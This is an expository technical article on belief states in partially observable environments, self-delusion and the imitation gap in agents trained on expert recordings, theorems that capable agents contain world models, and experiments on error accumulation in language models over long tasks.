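*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives an example of an agent in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely. It moves east and doesn't see the goal. The probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are now 10%, 45% and 45%. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent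 has seen only identical squares, but it can infer that it is probably on square 4, because if it had started on square 1 or 2, it would probably have seen the goal by now.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing else in the history would help the agent choose. An agent that updates its belief correctly can forget the individual commands and outputs. The POMDP then becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, and an action's reward is the average of its rewards in the states the agent might be in, weighted by their probabilities. The agent needs to keep the probabilities as well as the most likely state, because they affect whether it should gather more information. An agent that is 51% sure of the library version has much more reason to check than one that is 99% sure, even if their best guess is the same.

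### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example has two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen. It then hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time.

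If the agent opens a door at once, it earns $(10-100)/2=-45$ on average. After one growl, it can open the other door and be right 85% of the time, which is worth $0.85\times10-0.15\times100=-6.5$. After two growls from the same side, the probability of being right is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2+0.15^2}\approx0.97,$$

and opening is worth about +6.7. Growls from opposite sides cancel, so the whole belief depends on how many more growls have come from one side than from the other. The table works out the policy of listening until this lead reaches a chosen number and then opening.

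| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Value of opening | Average number of listens | Value after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

Listening loses a point and doesn't open a door or move the tiger, so an agent that valued actions only by their immediate reward or their effect on the environment would have no reason to listen. Listening is worthwhile only when the information it reveals is worth more than the lost point. The table shows that extending a lead of three growls to four doesn't meet that condition.

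In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the game continues after the agent opens a door, with the tiger placed at random again and later rewards discounted. The best policy is to open a door at a lead of two. A lead of three would be slightly better in a single round, but here each extra listen also delays the next reward. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent must wait for a lead of five, which takes about 15 listens on average.

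The POMDP framework does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the environment, since most do some of both. A `view` command almost exclusively gathers information. Running the tests reveals failures but may also leave files behind, and even a bad edit can be informative if the resulting error message includes the library version.

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, gave the tiger problem to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One version of the agent saw only the latest growl, and another kept a written summary of its belief. Each version opened a door after one growl, without listening again, in all 40 episodes. Each was right in 32, for an average return of −12. When a separate program calculated the exact belief and showed it to the model, the agent listened 1.45 times on average, was right in 38 of 40 episodes, and earned about +3.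 But in another run the same setup was right in 21 of 25 episodes and had a negative average return, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. The written summary made no difference, which suggests that putting uncertainty into words doesn't by itself lead a model to gather more evidence.

### What prediction already requires

A language model that only learns to predict can still have something like a belief state. Text has hidden causes, such as the writer's topic, knowledge and intentions, and a good predictor has to infer them from the words so far. For example, estimating who the murderer is helps to predict how a detective story continues.

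Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), using data whose hidden causes they knew. The data came from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move at random among hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. One such machine repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who knows this pattern but has seen no symbols gives 0 and 1 even odds of coming next. After "0 1" the odds are even again, because only the random bit can come next, but the observer is now sure that the symbol after that will be 0. So two belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

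Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from machines of this kind. They fitted a linear map from the residual stream, the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, to the ideal belief at each position. For a machine with three hidden states, the ideal beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from the network's activations. The pattern vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input. Another machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. For this machine, distances between the network's internal representations followed distances between belief states closely ($R^2=0.95$) and differences in next-symbol predictions much less ($R^2=0.31$), so the network represented information that it didn't need to predict the very next symbol.

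In this last case the belief state was spread over several layers and could not be read from the final one. This agrees with a theorem in *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) that next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state at the input to the output layer. A predictor may lose some of the distinctions it made earlier by the time it produces a token.

Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. While a language model wrote text, Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight directions arranged in a ring, switching to a neighbouring direction about every 20 tokens. A new model with 110 million parameters was then trained from scratch on this text. A linear readout of its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with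 76% for an ideal observer who knew the exact probabilities and 12.5% for a blind guess. A control model, trained on text in which the directions switched in no particular order, reached 52%. The two models did equally well before the first switch in a document, so the first model's advantage seems to come from learning which directions tend to follow which, as the sum in the belief update requires.

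The evidence from models trained on real text is weaker. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2, after reading roughly 100 numbers drawn from an unknown distribution, both predicts according to that distribution and encodes it in its activations. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity looked like a mixture of a few hidden states. The mixture predicted the next token better than any single feature in 5 of 13 candidate groups and in none of three random control groups. Only one of the five also had support from an experiment that directly altered the activations, and Levinson treats the result as preliminary.

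Training a model to predict therefore already rewards it for inferring hidden causes. A model reading the transcript of someone else's tiger game could update its belief after every growl, but it would never have to decide whether to give up a point to hear another growl, because the transcript already determines what evidence comes next. An agent has to choose what to find out and keep the answer until it needs it. The command that printed the library version may be 200 commands back, and the scaffold may have cut it from the context or reduced it to a summary that omits how sure the agent was. Some memory systems, such as the one Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Belief Memory*, try to preserve that confidence by storing probabilities.

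### Mistaking one's own guess for evidence

A predictor can also go wrong when it begins to act, because its own actions enter the history it conditions on. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but never sees $\theta$.

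The model learns the recordings perfectly. It correctly predicts that the expert will open box 1 half the time and that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When an informed expert opens box 1, that is excellent evidence that the prize is there.

Now the model chooses, and because it has no information about $\theta$, it picks each box with probability 1/2. Suppose it picks box 1. Its history then shows that someone opened box 1, as in half of the recordings, so the model predicts the prize with probability 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain of finding the prize there, although the true probability is 1/2 in both cases.

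The error comes from treating an intervention as an observation. In the recordings, $\theta$ caused the action, so the action carried information about $\theta$. When the model picks at random, nothing connects its pick to the prize's location. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causality, marks an action that someone sets from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. Ortega and colleagues compare the belief about $\theta$ after an action $a$ and its outcome $o$ under the two readings. If the action counts as an observation,

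$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta).$$

If it counts as an intervention,

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta).$$

In both formulas, $\propto$ means that the results for the possible values of $\theta$ still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The only difference is the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that the expert would have taken this action. It belongs in the formula when the expert acted and has no place there when the model did. Without it, the prediction before opening the box is

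$$P(\text{prize}\mid\mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)=\tfrac12.$$

An agent can still learn from what happens after it acts, since $P(o\mid\theta,a)$ appears in both formulas. For example, finding a frog reveals where the prize is.

Over many steps, self-delusion can make a model keep repeating the same action. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss cuts the odds that arm 3, rather than arm 1, is best to a third of what they were. But an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm, so a model that treats its own pull as an expert's also multiplies the odds by six. The odds in favour of arm 3 therefore double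 after a loss. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, such a model pulled arm 3 19 times and won 5 times, though arm 1 was best. It settled on arm 1 in only one of three runs. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms and was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to do more than illustrate the pattern, but the change in the odds explains it.

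The same thing could happen in language. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that has no information about who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The name is now in the model's context, where it looks as if someone who knew the answer wrote it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. A bug-fixing agent might likewise guess that the server runs version 2, the more common version, write this down, and then carry on as though it had checked.

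This problem is different from distribution shift, because "someone opened box 1" is a history the model saw in training. A larger model trained on unlimited recordings of the same kind, with no prediction error, would still predict a prize every time.

### When the problem disappears

If the model can see $\theta$, its own action provides no further evidence about $\theta$, and the two formulas give the same prediction. The formulas also agree if no hidden fact influences both the expert's actions and their outcomes. In other cases, observations can reveal the task so clearly that the spurious evidence from the action hardly matters. For example, if the first error log includes the library version, the agent's earlier guess about it soon becomes irrelevant. Ortega and colleagues expect many practical domains to be like this. The danger is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and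 the agent can't gather more.

For the remaining cases, Ortega and colleagues propose training with two kinds of signal. The agent and an expert go through an episode together, and only the expert knows $\theta$. At each step, the agent assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, then samples its own action. The expert then reveals the action it would have taken, $\bar a$, and the agent incurs a loss of $-\log P(\bar a)$. The episode continues from the agent's action, not the expert's. They call this counterfactual teaching, because the signal concerns an action that nobody took. For observations they use factual teaching, which is the ordinary prediction loss on what the environment returned.

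In the box game, the agent now opens boxes at random during training and finds a frog half the time. It learns to assign probability 1/2 to finding the prize after its own choice. Ortega and colleagues prove that, in general, a flexible enough network trained this way learns to treat all past actions as interventions when it makes predictions.

The procedure closely resembles DAgger, where the expert also labels situations that the learner has reached. DAgger is meant to correct distribution shift, so it becomes less useful as the learner's predictions improve. But when $\theta$ is hidden, the learner needs the expert's labels however well it predicts the recordings. Recordings can't replace the expert, because if the agent opens box 2 where the recording has box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that begins with box 2 is no substitute, because it probably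 comes from an episode with a different $\theta$.

A reinforcement learning agent avoids much of this, because it learns the results of its actions by taking them. Douglas and colleagues proved that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion in a simple case, and tested the idea with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game and five varied. A small transformer trained on recordings of experts, who always knew all 15, learned the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five. Since the experts had always succeeded, it predicted that it would succeed too. Further training on the model's own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the divergence between its predicted probabilities and the true ones from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of games it solved barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training corrected the model's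 confidence in its guesses but gave it no information about the five settings that varied.

They also found a version of the problem in which the hidden fact is who will make the next moves. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, and starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. A model trained on games between players who choose at random will usually play a heart when asked for the opening move of a winning game. Those players win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, because they must happen to play two more, so only a third of their wins begin that way. The prediction is accurate for those players but not for the model, which could follow a diamond with two more and win every time. Retraining the model on its own games helps here as well. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average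 score of a model playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

These tests used small networks and artificial games, and Douglas and colleagues name testing full-scale language models as the next step. G. and Lindsey (2026) provide indirect evidence about such models in *From Simulation to Enaction*. They gave five assistant models their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts and measured how confident each model was about the next token. Every model was more confident when reading its own answers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed no such effect before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and the effect was roughly absent in assistants of about 2 billion parameters.

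A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from other people's, and these models apparently can. But self-delusion would also make a model more confident after reading its own text. A direct test would be to hide a fact from the model, have it guess the fact, and check whether the guess changed its later estimate.

### Experts who never look

Treating actions correctly still doesn't teach an agent to listen. In the tiger problem, an expert who knows where the tiger is opens the safe door immediately and earns 10 every time. The expert opens the left door in half of the recordings and the right door in the other half, and never listens. A model that imitates the recordings perfectly, without knowing where the tiger is, opens a door at random and earns −45 on average. It would have earned about 4 on average if it had ignored the recordings and listened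 until it had heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) uses a similar puzzle, in which an expert who knows which door hides the reward opens it at once. It shows that a student imitating the expert learns to average over the information only the expert had, and calls the resulting difference in policy the imitation gap. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert who sees the full state never demonstrates exploration. Such an expert doesn't need to explore, and time spent exploring would make the demonstration worse by the expert's own standard.

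Asking the expert for more advice doesn't help either, because the expert will tell a learner standing in front of the doors to open one of them, never to listen. With counterfactual teaching, the learner would correctly predict a 50% chance of a tiger and open a door anyway. This training produces a policy that amounts to Thompson sampling, which draws a guess about $\theta$ from the current belief and then does what the expert would do if the guess were true. Thompson sampling works well for the slot machines, because each pull provides some information and a bad pull loses little. In the tiger problem, the useful information comes from listening, which the expert never does, and acting on a guess can lose 100 points.

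How much this matters depends on whether the learner discovers the hidden fact in time. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) studies tasks in which the learner's history eventually reveals what the expert knew from the start. If early mistakes are recoverable, a learner that trains on its own trajectories can match or nearly match the expert's average performance over a long episode. For example, an agent that picks the wrong library version might see the tests fail, switch versions and then behave as the expert would, having lost only a few commands. Switching would not repair the shop's price records if the wrong choice had already corrupted them.

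Sometimes we can tell in advance whether imitation can work. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether the demonstrations and the assumptions in a causal diagram are enough for imitation. The diagram shows which variables influence which, and which of them the learner can observe. When the test fails, imitation may still be feasible using exact probabilities from the expert's trajectories. The test needs a correct diagram, though, and nobody has one that covers everything a programmer knows about a company's software.

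Other methods also learn from a source other than the expert. Adaptive insubordination combines imitation with reinforcement learning and varies the weight on each, so that the student can learn from rewards what it can't learn by imitating the teacher. The Bayesian method starts with assumptions about what the task might reward, refines them using the demonstrations and a simulator, and derives a policy that explores where the expert's behaviour leaves uncertainty.

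A simpler response would be to choose different experts. A programmer who has maintained the shop's code for years knows the library version and types the fix. A newcomer would look up the version first, and the recording would include the lookup commands. Given the imitation gap, the newcomer's slower session could be better training data for an agent that also starts without knowing the version.

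### How hard the general problem is

Planning is hard even for an agent with a perfect model of its environment, because its plan must cover every series of observations it might receive. The tiger problem has three actions and, after listening, two possible observations. A four-step plan has 15 decision points, one for each possible observation history, so there are $3^{15}$ such plans, or about 14 million. A ten-step plan has 1,023 decision points.

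Clever algorithms discard most of these plans early, but this has limits. Chattopadhayay and Halder cite the classical result that exact planning in a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as anything in this class, and most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve such problems in polynomial time. If the horizon is not much larger than the description of the problem, planning is also in PSPACE, and therefore PSPACE-complete, because a program can explore the possible futures one branch at a time and store only the current branch and some running totals. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

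These results concern the worst case, and some problems are easier. The best policy for the tiger problem, for example, needs only a running count of growls. But Kaelbling and colleagues reported that in practice their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, though approximate methods found a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states. Most of the difficulty goes away if the agent can see the state, since standard algorithms then find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time for a fixed discount factor.

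An agent that doesn't know how its environment works must also learn this, which can take many attempts. For example, a combination lock might have a fixed code of 20 binary digits and open only if all of them are correct. The hidden state is whether the digits entered so far are correct. If the agent gets no feedback until the last digit, each failed attempt rules out only one of the $2^{20}$ possible codes. Even the best learning algorithm then needs about half a million attempts on average, and each extra digit doubles this number.

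If a light is added that stays on while every digit so far is right, the agent knows the first time it goes out that the last digit was wrong. Each digit has only one alternative, so the agent needs at most 20 failed attempts. Even if the light is right only 85% of the time, like the growls, the agent can test each digit 15 times and go with the majority, which finds the whole code in 300 attempts with a probability of about 99%.

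A software agent usually gets useful feedback as it works, because commands print errors and many of them show where the problem is. A hidden test suite that returns only a pass or a fail at the end doesn't provide this information.

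## Theory: what distant goals require a model to know

An agent may not have to predict much when every command returns useful feedback. If its repair breaks the invoicing code, an error message shows this, and the agent can correct the edit without having learned how the repaired code and the invoicing code interact. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) recounts a more general version of this view from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held in "Intelligence without representation" (1991) that the world is its own best model. An agent that keeps sensing and acting could then behave intelligently without learning an explicit representation of its surroundings. Richens and colleagues grant that model-free agents, which learn what to do but have no explicit model of what will happen, have largely borne this out. But they also prove that if an agent can reach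 a wide enough range of distant goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one in.

Here, a world model predicts what the environment will do after a given action. Richens and colleagues define it as any estimate $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ of the transition rule with a known limit on its error. Many researchers use the term more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) defines a world model as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, which is broad enough to include video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together. The small transformers that tracked the hidden states of simple machines would count under Zhu's definition but not under the narrower one, because nobody acted on those machines.

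Zhu also points out that one network can be both the policy and the world model. Given the same history, the policy predicts the next action and the world model predicts the next observation. So the dispute with Brooks is about what an agent must know, whether or not that knowledge is in a separate network.

### A bound on ignorance

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A sub-goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is one sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer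 and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. When the best agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ must succeed at least 54% of the time. Writing $p$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, the theorem states that one can compute an estimate $\hat p$ from the policy alone, with

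$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth of goals, $n$ | Largest error, $\delta=0.1$ | Largest error, $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The entry of 0.71 places no useful limit on the error, since a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But the last entry is surprisingly strong. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must still encode the probability to within 0.07.

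The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $p$ is 0.01, the largest error at depth 101 and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.015, so the bound allows an estimate of zero. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long goals without knowing about a fault that occurs once in a hundred runs.

### Reading a probability off a bet

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails though nothing has changed, and that it passes with probability 0.7. The agent can meet its goal in either of two ways. It can type `ls` first and then see the test pass at most $k$ times in ten runs, or type `view` first and then see it pass more than $k$ times. The first command doesn't affect the test and only commits the agent to one of the bets before it has seen any runs.

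When $k$ is 6, the chance of more than six passes is 65%, so a perfect agent types `view`. When $k$ is 7, the chance of more than seven passes is only 38%, so it types `ls`. By trying every value of $k$, anyone can see that the agent's choice flips at 7 and estimate the probability as 7/10. In general, the choice flips at the median number of passes, which always differs from $p$ times the number of runs by at most one.

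An imperfect agent may flip in the wrong place, but only where the two bets are nearly equal. With $\delta=0.1$, the agent in this example still has to flip at exactly 7, because choosing wrongly at 6 would give it a 35% chance of success when 65% was possible. With $\delta=0.5$, it could flip at 6, 7 or 8. More runs help because the share of passes varies less around 0.7, so the range of close bets becomes a smaller fraction of the total. Each run adds two sub-goals, running the test and getting a particular result, and the opening command adds one, so a goal of depth 101 contains 50 runs.

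The theorem assumes the agent is competent at every goal up to depth $n$, but Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires competence only at these bets, one for each value of $k$.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns an agent that is optimal only for goals that its next action either achieves or fails to achieve. They prove that no procedure can use this agent's policy to narrow the possible range of any transition probability. If the agent wants the program to be running after its next command, it must know which command makes this most likely, but not whether the chance is 90% or 9%. The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so the policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

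When consequences are delayed, an agent needs to know how likely each step is to succeed, as well as which step is more likely to succeed. Suppose it can finish a task through one risky step that works half the time or through ten safer steps that must all work. If each safer step works 90% of the time, all ten work only 35% of the time, so the risky step is better. At 95% per step, the safer route is better because it works 60% of the time. Each safer step is more likely to work than the risky one in both cases, so an agent that knew only this ranking couldn't tell which route to take.

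"Distant" here refers to the number of sub-goals, not to time. The goal of eventually reaching one particular state has a depth of 1, even if it takes a thousand steps, and neither theorem settles what an agent must know if it is good only at depth-1 goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) gives a partial answer for agents that maximise a single reward. To someone who starts with no knowledge of the environment, an optimal deterministic policy reveals exactly $N\log_2 m$ bits about it, where $N$ is the number of states and $m$ the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, enough to specify one action in each state, whereas the full transition rule has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with a single goal therefore needs some knowledge of its environment, but far less than a full model.

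### Agents that break the assumptions

The assumption that an agent has the same modest failure rate on every goal is unlikely to hold for real agents. Richens and colleagues tested what happens when it fails, using a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned its own world model from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps, then used it to plan. The recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices.

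At every depth, all the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still worked fairly well. When the goal depth increased from 10 to 600, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents trained on the longest walks, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those trained on the shortest. This is probably because the procedure recovers the agent's own model, including its mistakes, which deeper goals can't correct.

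These results suggest that a low average failure rate may be enough in practice. They don't show that model-free agents learn world models, because every agent in the experiment had a world model from the start.

### Randomised agents and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the probability can also be estimated from an agent whose choices are partly random, provided its failure rate is below one half. Such an agent must favour the better bet whenever the two bets' chances of success are far enough apart, so the point where its preference flips still reveals the probability. The proof doesn't cover higher failure rates because an agent that tossed a coin between the bets would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is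 somewhat weaker than for deterministic agents. For an event with a probability of 0.5, $\delta=0.1$ and goals of depth 101, the largest error is about 0.12 instead of 0.07.

Cifuentes also requires less generality from the agent. The original bets are complicated goals, because "at most seven passes in ten runs" covers every order in which the passes could come. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one pass or $m$ failures in a row. If the test passes 20% of the time, seven failures in a row have a 21% chance and eight have a 17% chance. An optimal agent will therefore bet on the failures when $m$ is 7 and on the single pass when $m$ is 8. These two choices are enough to place the probability of a pass between 0.19 and 0.20. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the original bound of $1/\sqrt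 n$.

### When the state is hidden

The first theorem requires the agent to see the full state, which the bug-fixing agent never does. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomised agents still holds when the agent receives only observations. The goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them as reliably as possible by making its opening bet and then acting at random until it has happened to try the action in the right state often enough. It only needs to know which bet is more likely to win, which depends on the hidden transition probability. It may never find out which state it is in or whether it has succeeded, so the proof doesn't show that a competent agent must infer the hidden state.

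The result even covers an environment in which all states look identical. An agent there could not learn the transition probabilities from its own observations, so the theorem describes what a competent agent would have to know without showing that anyone could train one. Cifuentes acknowledges that an optimal agent in this environment wouldn't need those probabilities if the goals referred to observations instead of true states. Cifuentes also notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the theorem false, because acting at random would no longer be the best strategy.

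Goals about true states can still be natural. For example, a hidden test suite checks the actual program, and an agent can pass or fail it without learning which. Goals about observations suit other cases, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) analyses such goals. Its agents bet on whether a given series of actions will produce a given kind of observation, and they need to do well only on average over a set of these bets. Their choices don't determine the hidden transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. But good performance requires memory. Suppose an early command printed the version of a library, and everything the agent sees now is the same for both versions. A certain test passes 90% of the time with one version and 10% of the time with the other. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that remembers the version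 can win 90% of its bets on this test, while an agent whose memory no longer distinguishes the histories will win half. An agent that wins much more than half must therefore have kept the information.

A bet at even odds shows only whether the agent considers an event more likely than not. Nayebi recovers the probability itself by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known chances of winning. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also places the world model in memory, because an agent that sees only its own trajectory must store there whatever it knows about its current environment.

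Nayebi shows that in the fully observed case, the recovered probabilities describe what follows an intervention, $P(s'\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a))$, provided that the agent's choice of an action counts as an intervention. A model can fail to learn probabilities of this kind from recordings of an expert who used information the recordings leave out. The recovered knowledge doesn't extend to counterfactuals, such as whether a test that failed after one edit would have passed after another.

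### How much of the environment?

The original theorem assumes that one limit on the failure rate holds for all goals up to depth $n$, and it guarantees an arbitrarily accurate model if $n$ is large enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that some imperfect agents can't meet any such limit at every depth. If a deterministic agent chooses from the current state and the goal alone and is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 100% there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, on which it does worse.

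Lu and colleagues argue that agents have accurate models of the parts of the environment they rely on, but not necessarily of the rest. Many web tasks, for example, depend on a few steps such as logging in or submitting a form, and an agent can do well while being wrong about pages it never uses. They therefore test transitions one at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the transition being tested. At a depth of 100 in a 20-state environment, their method guaranteed an error of at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the original theorem. However, the procedure needs the true transition probabilities, or good estimates of them, to decide which transitions qualify. It is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a known test environment but can't reveal how an unknown one works.

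Lu and colleagues gave an agent an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze, learned from random exploration. The agent took nearly the best route when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the audit, but it often got stuck in a loop when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) similarly prove that agents carrying out requests in ordinary language must have partial world models, which cover the actions relevant to what users want. In tabletop robotics tasks, planning with partial models earned higher rewards than planning with full ones because there were fewer possibilities to search.

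### Containing a model and consulting one

All these theorems concern information that an outsider could extract from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues make clear that the theorems don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A lookup table would satisfy the first theorem. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and with 50 runs per bet, a table of 100,000 opening moves would be enough to estimate them all. The table wouldn't predict anything, though whoever filled it in would have needed the probabilities or some equivalent. The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*, but the later title uses "contain", which is closer to what the paper proves.

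Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970) is famous for the conclusion that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller's policy is deterministic. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, which would hardly count as a model. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it recovers probabilities that predict what the environment will do.

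The assumptions about the environment are harder to meet in real software, which changes with every update and rarely returns to exactly the same state. The theorem also requires that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes. If the agent deletes the only copy of the customer database, it can't return to a state in which the database exists, so the theorem doesn't apply to the delayed consequences that matter most. Common sense suggests that knowing what a command will do is even more valuable in such cases, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

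Brooks's view also remains partly tenable, because the proof assumes the agent must bet before it has seen any results. If the agent could run the flaky test 50 times before choosing, it could learn the probability from the results without knowing anything about it beforehand. Richens and colleagues expect that some learning during use will be necessary where nobody can learn an accurate model in advance. Learning during use works as long as observing the results takes little effort and the agent can undo its mistakes. An agent about to run a command that permanently changes the shop's price records can't find out what the command does by trying it first.

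## Experiments on trained models: mistakes, changes and hidden facts

The theory covers what can go wrong for some learner in some environment. To find out what does go wrong with a particular model, researchers can keep its weights fixed and change one thing it sees, such as its own earlier answers or the result of a command. If accuracy falls and nothing else differs, the change caused the fall. This identifies a cause of failure in that model, but it doesn't show whether more training would remove the cause or whether the next model will share it.

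### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

A model that fails at a long task may have planned badly or carried out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues built a task that required no planning and no knowledge beyond what the prompt supplied. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total that started at 0, and report the new total. In the main test, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

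The test used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. By the horizon formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would complete about 69 turns before its chance of a run without mistakes fell to half. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, which is a little surprising because their extra knowledge doesn't help with this task.

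One wrong total makes the later totals wrong, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn separately, counting it as right if the model added the right number to the last total it had reported. This accuracy also fell as the task went on. The drop came either from the growing length of the conversation or from the models' own earlier mistakes in it.

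To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When every earlier answer was right, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length itself lowers accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

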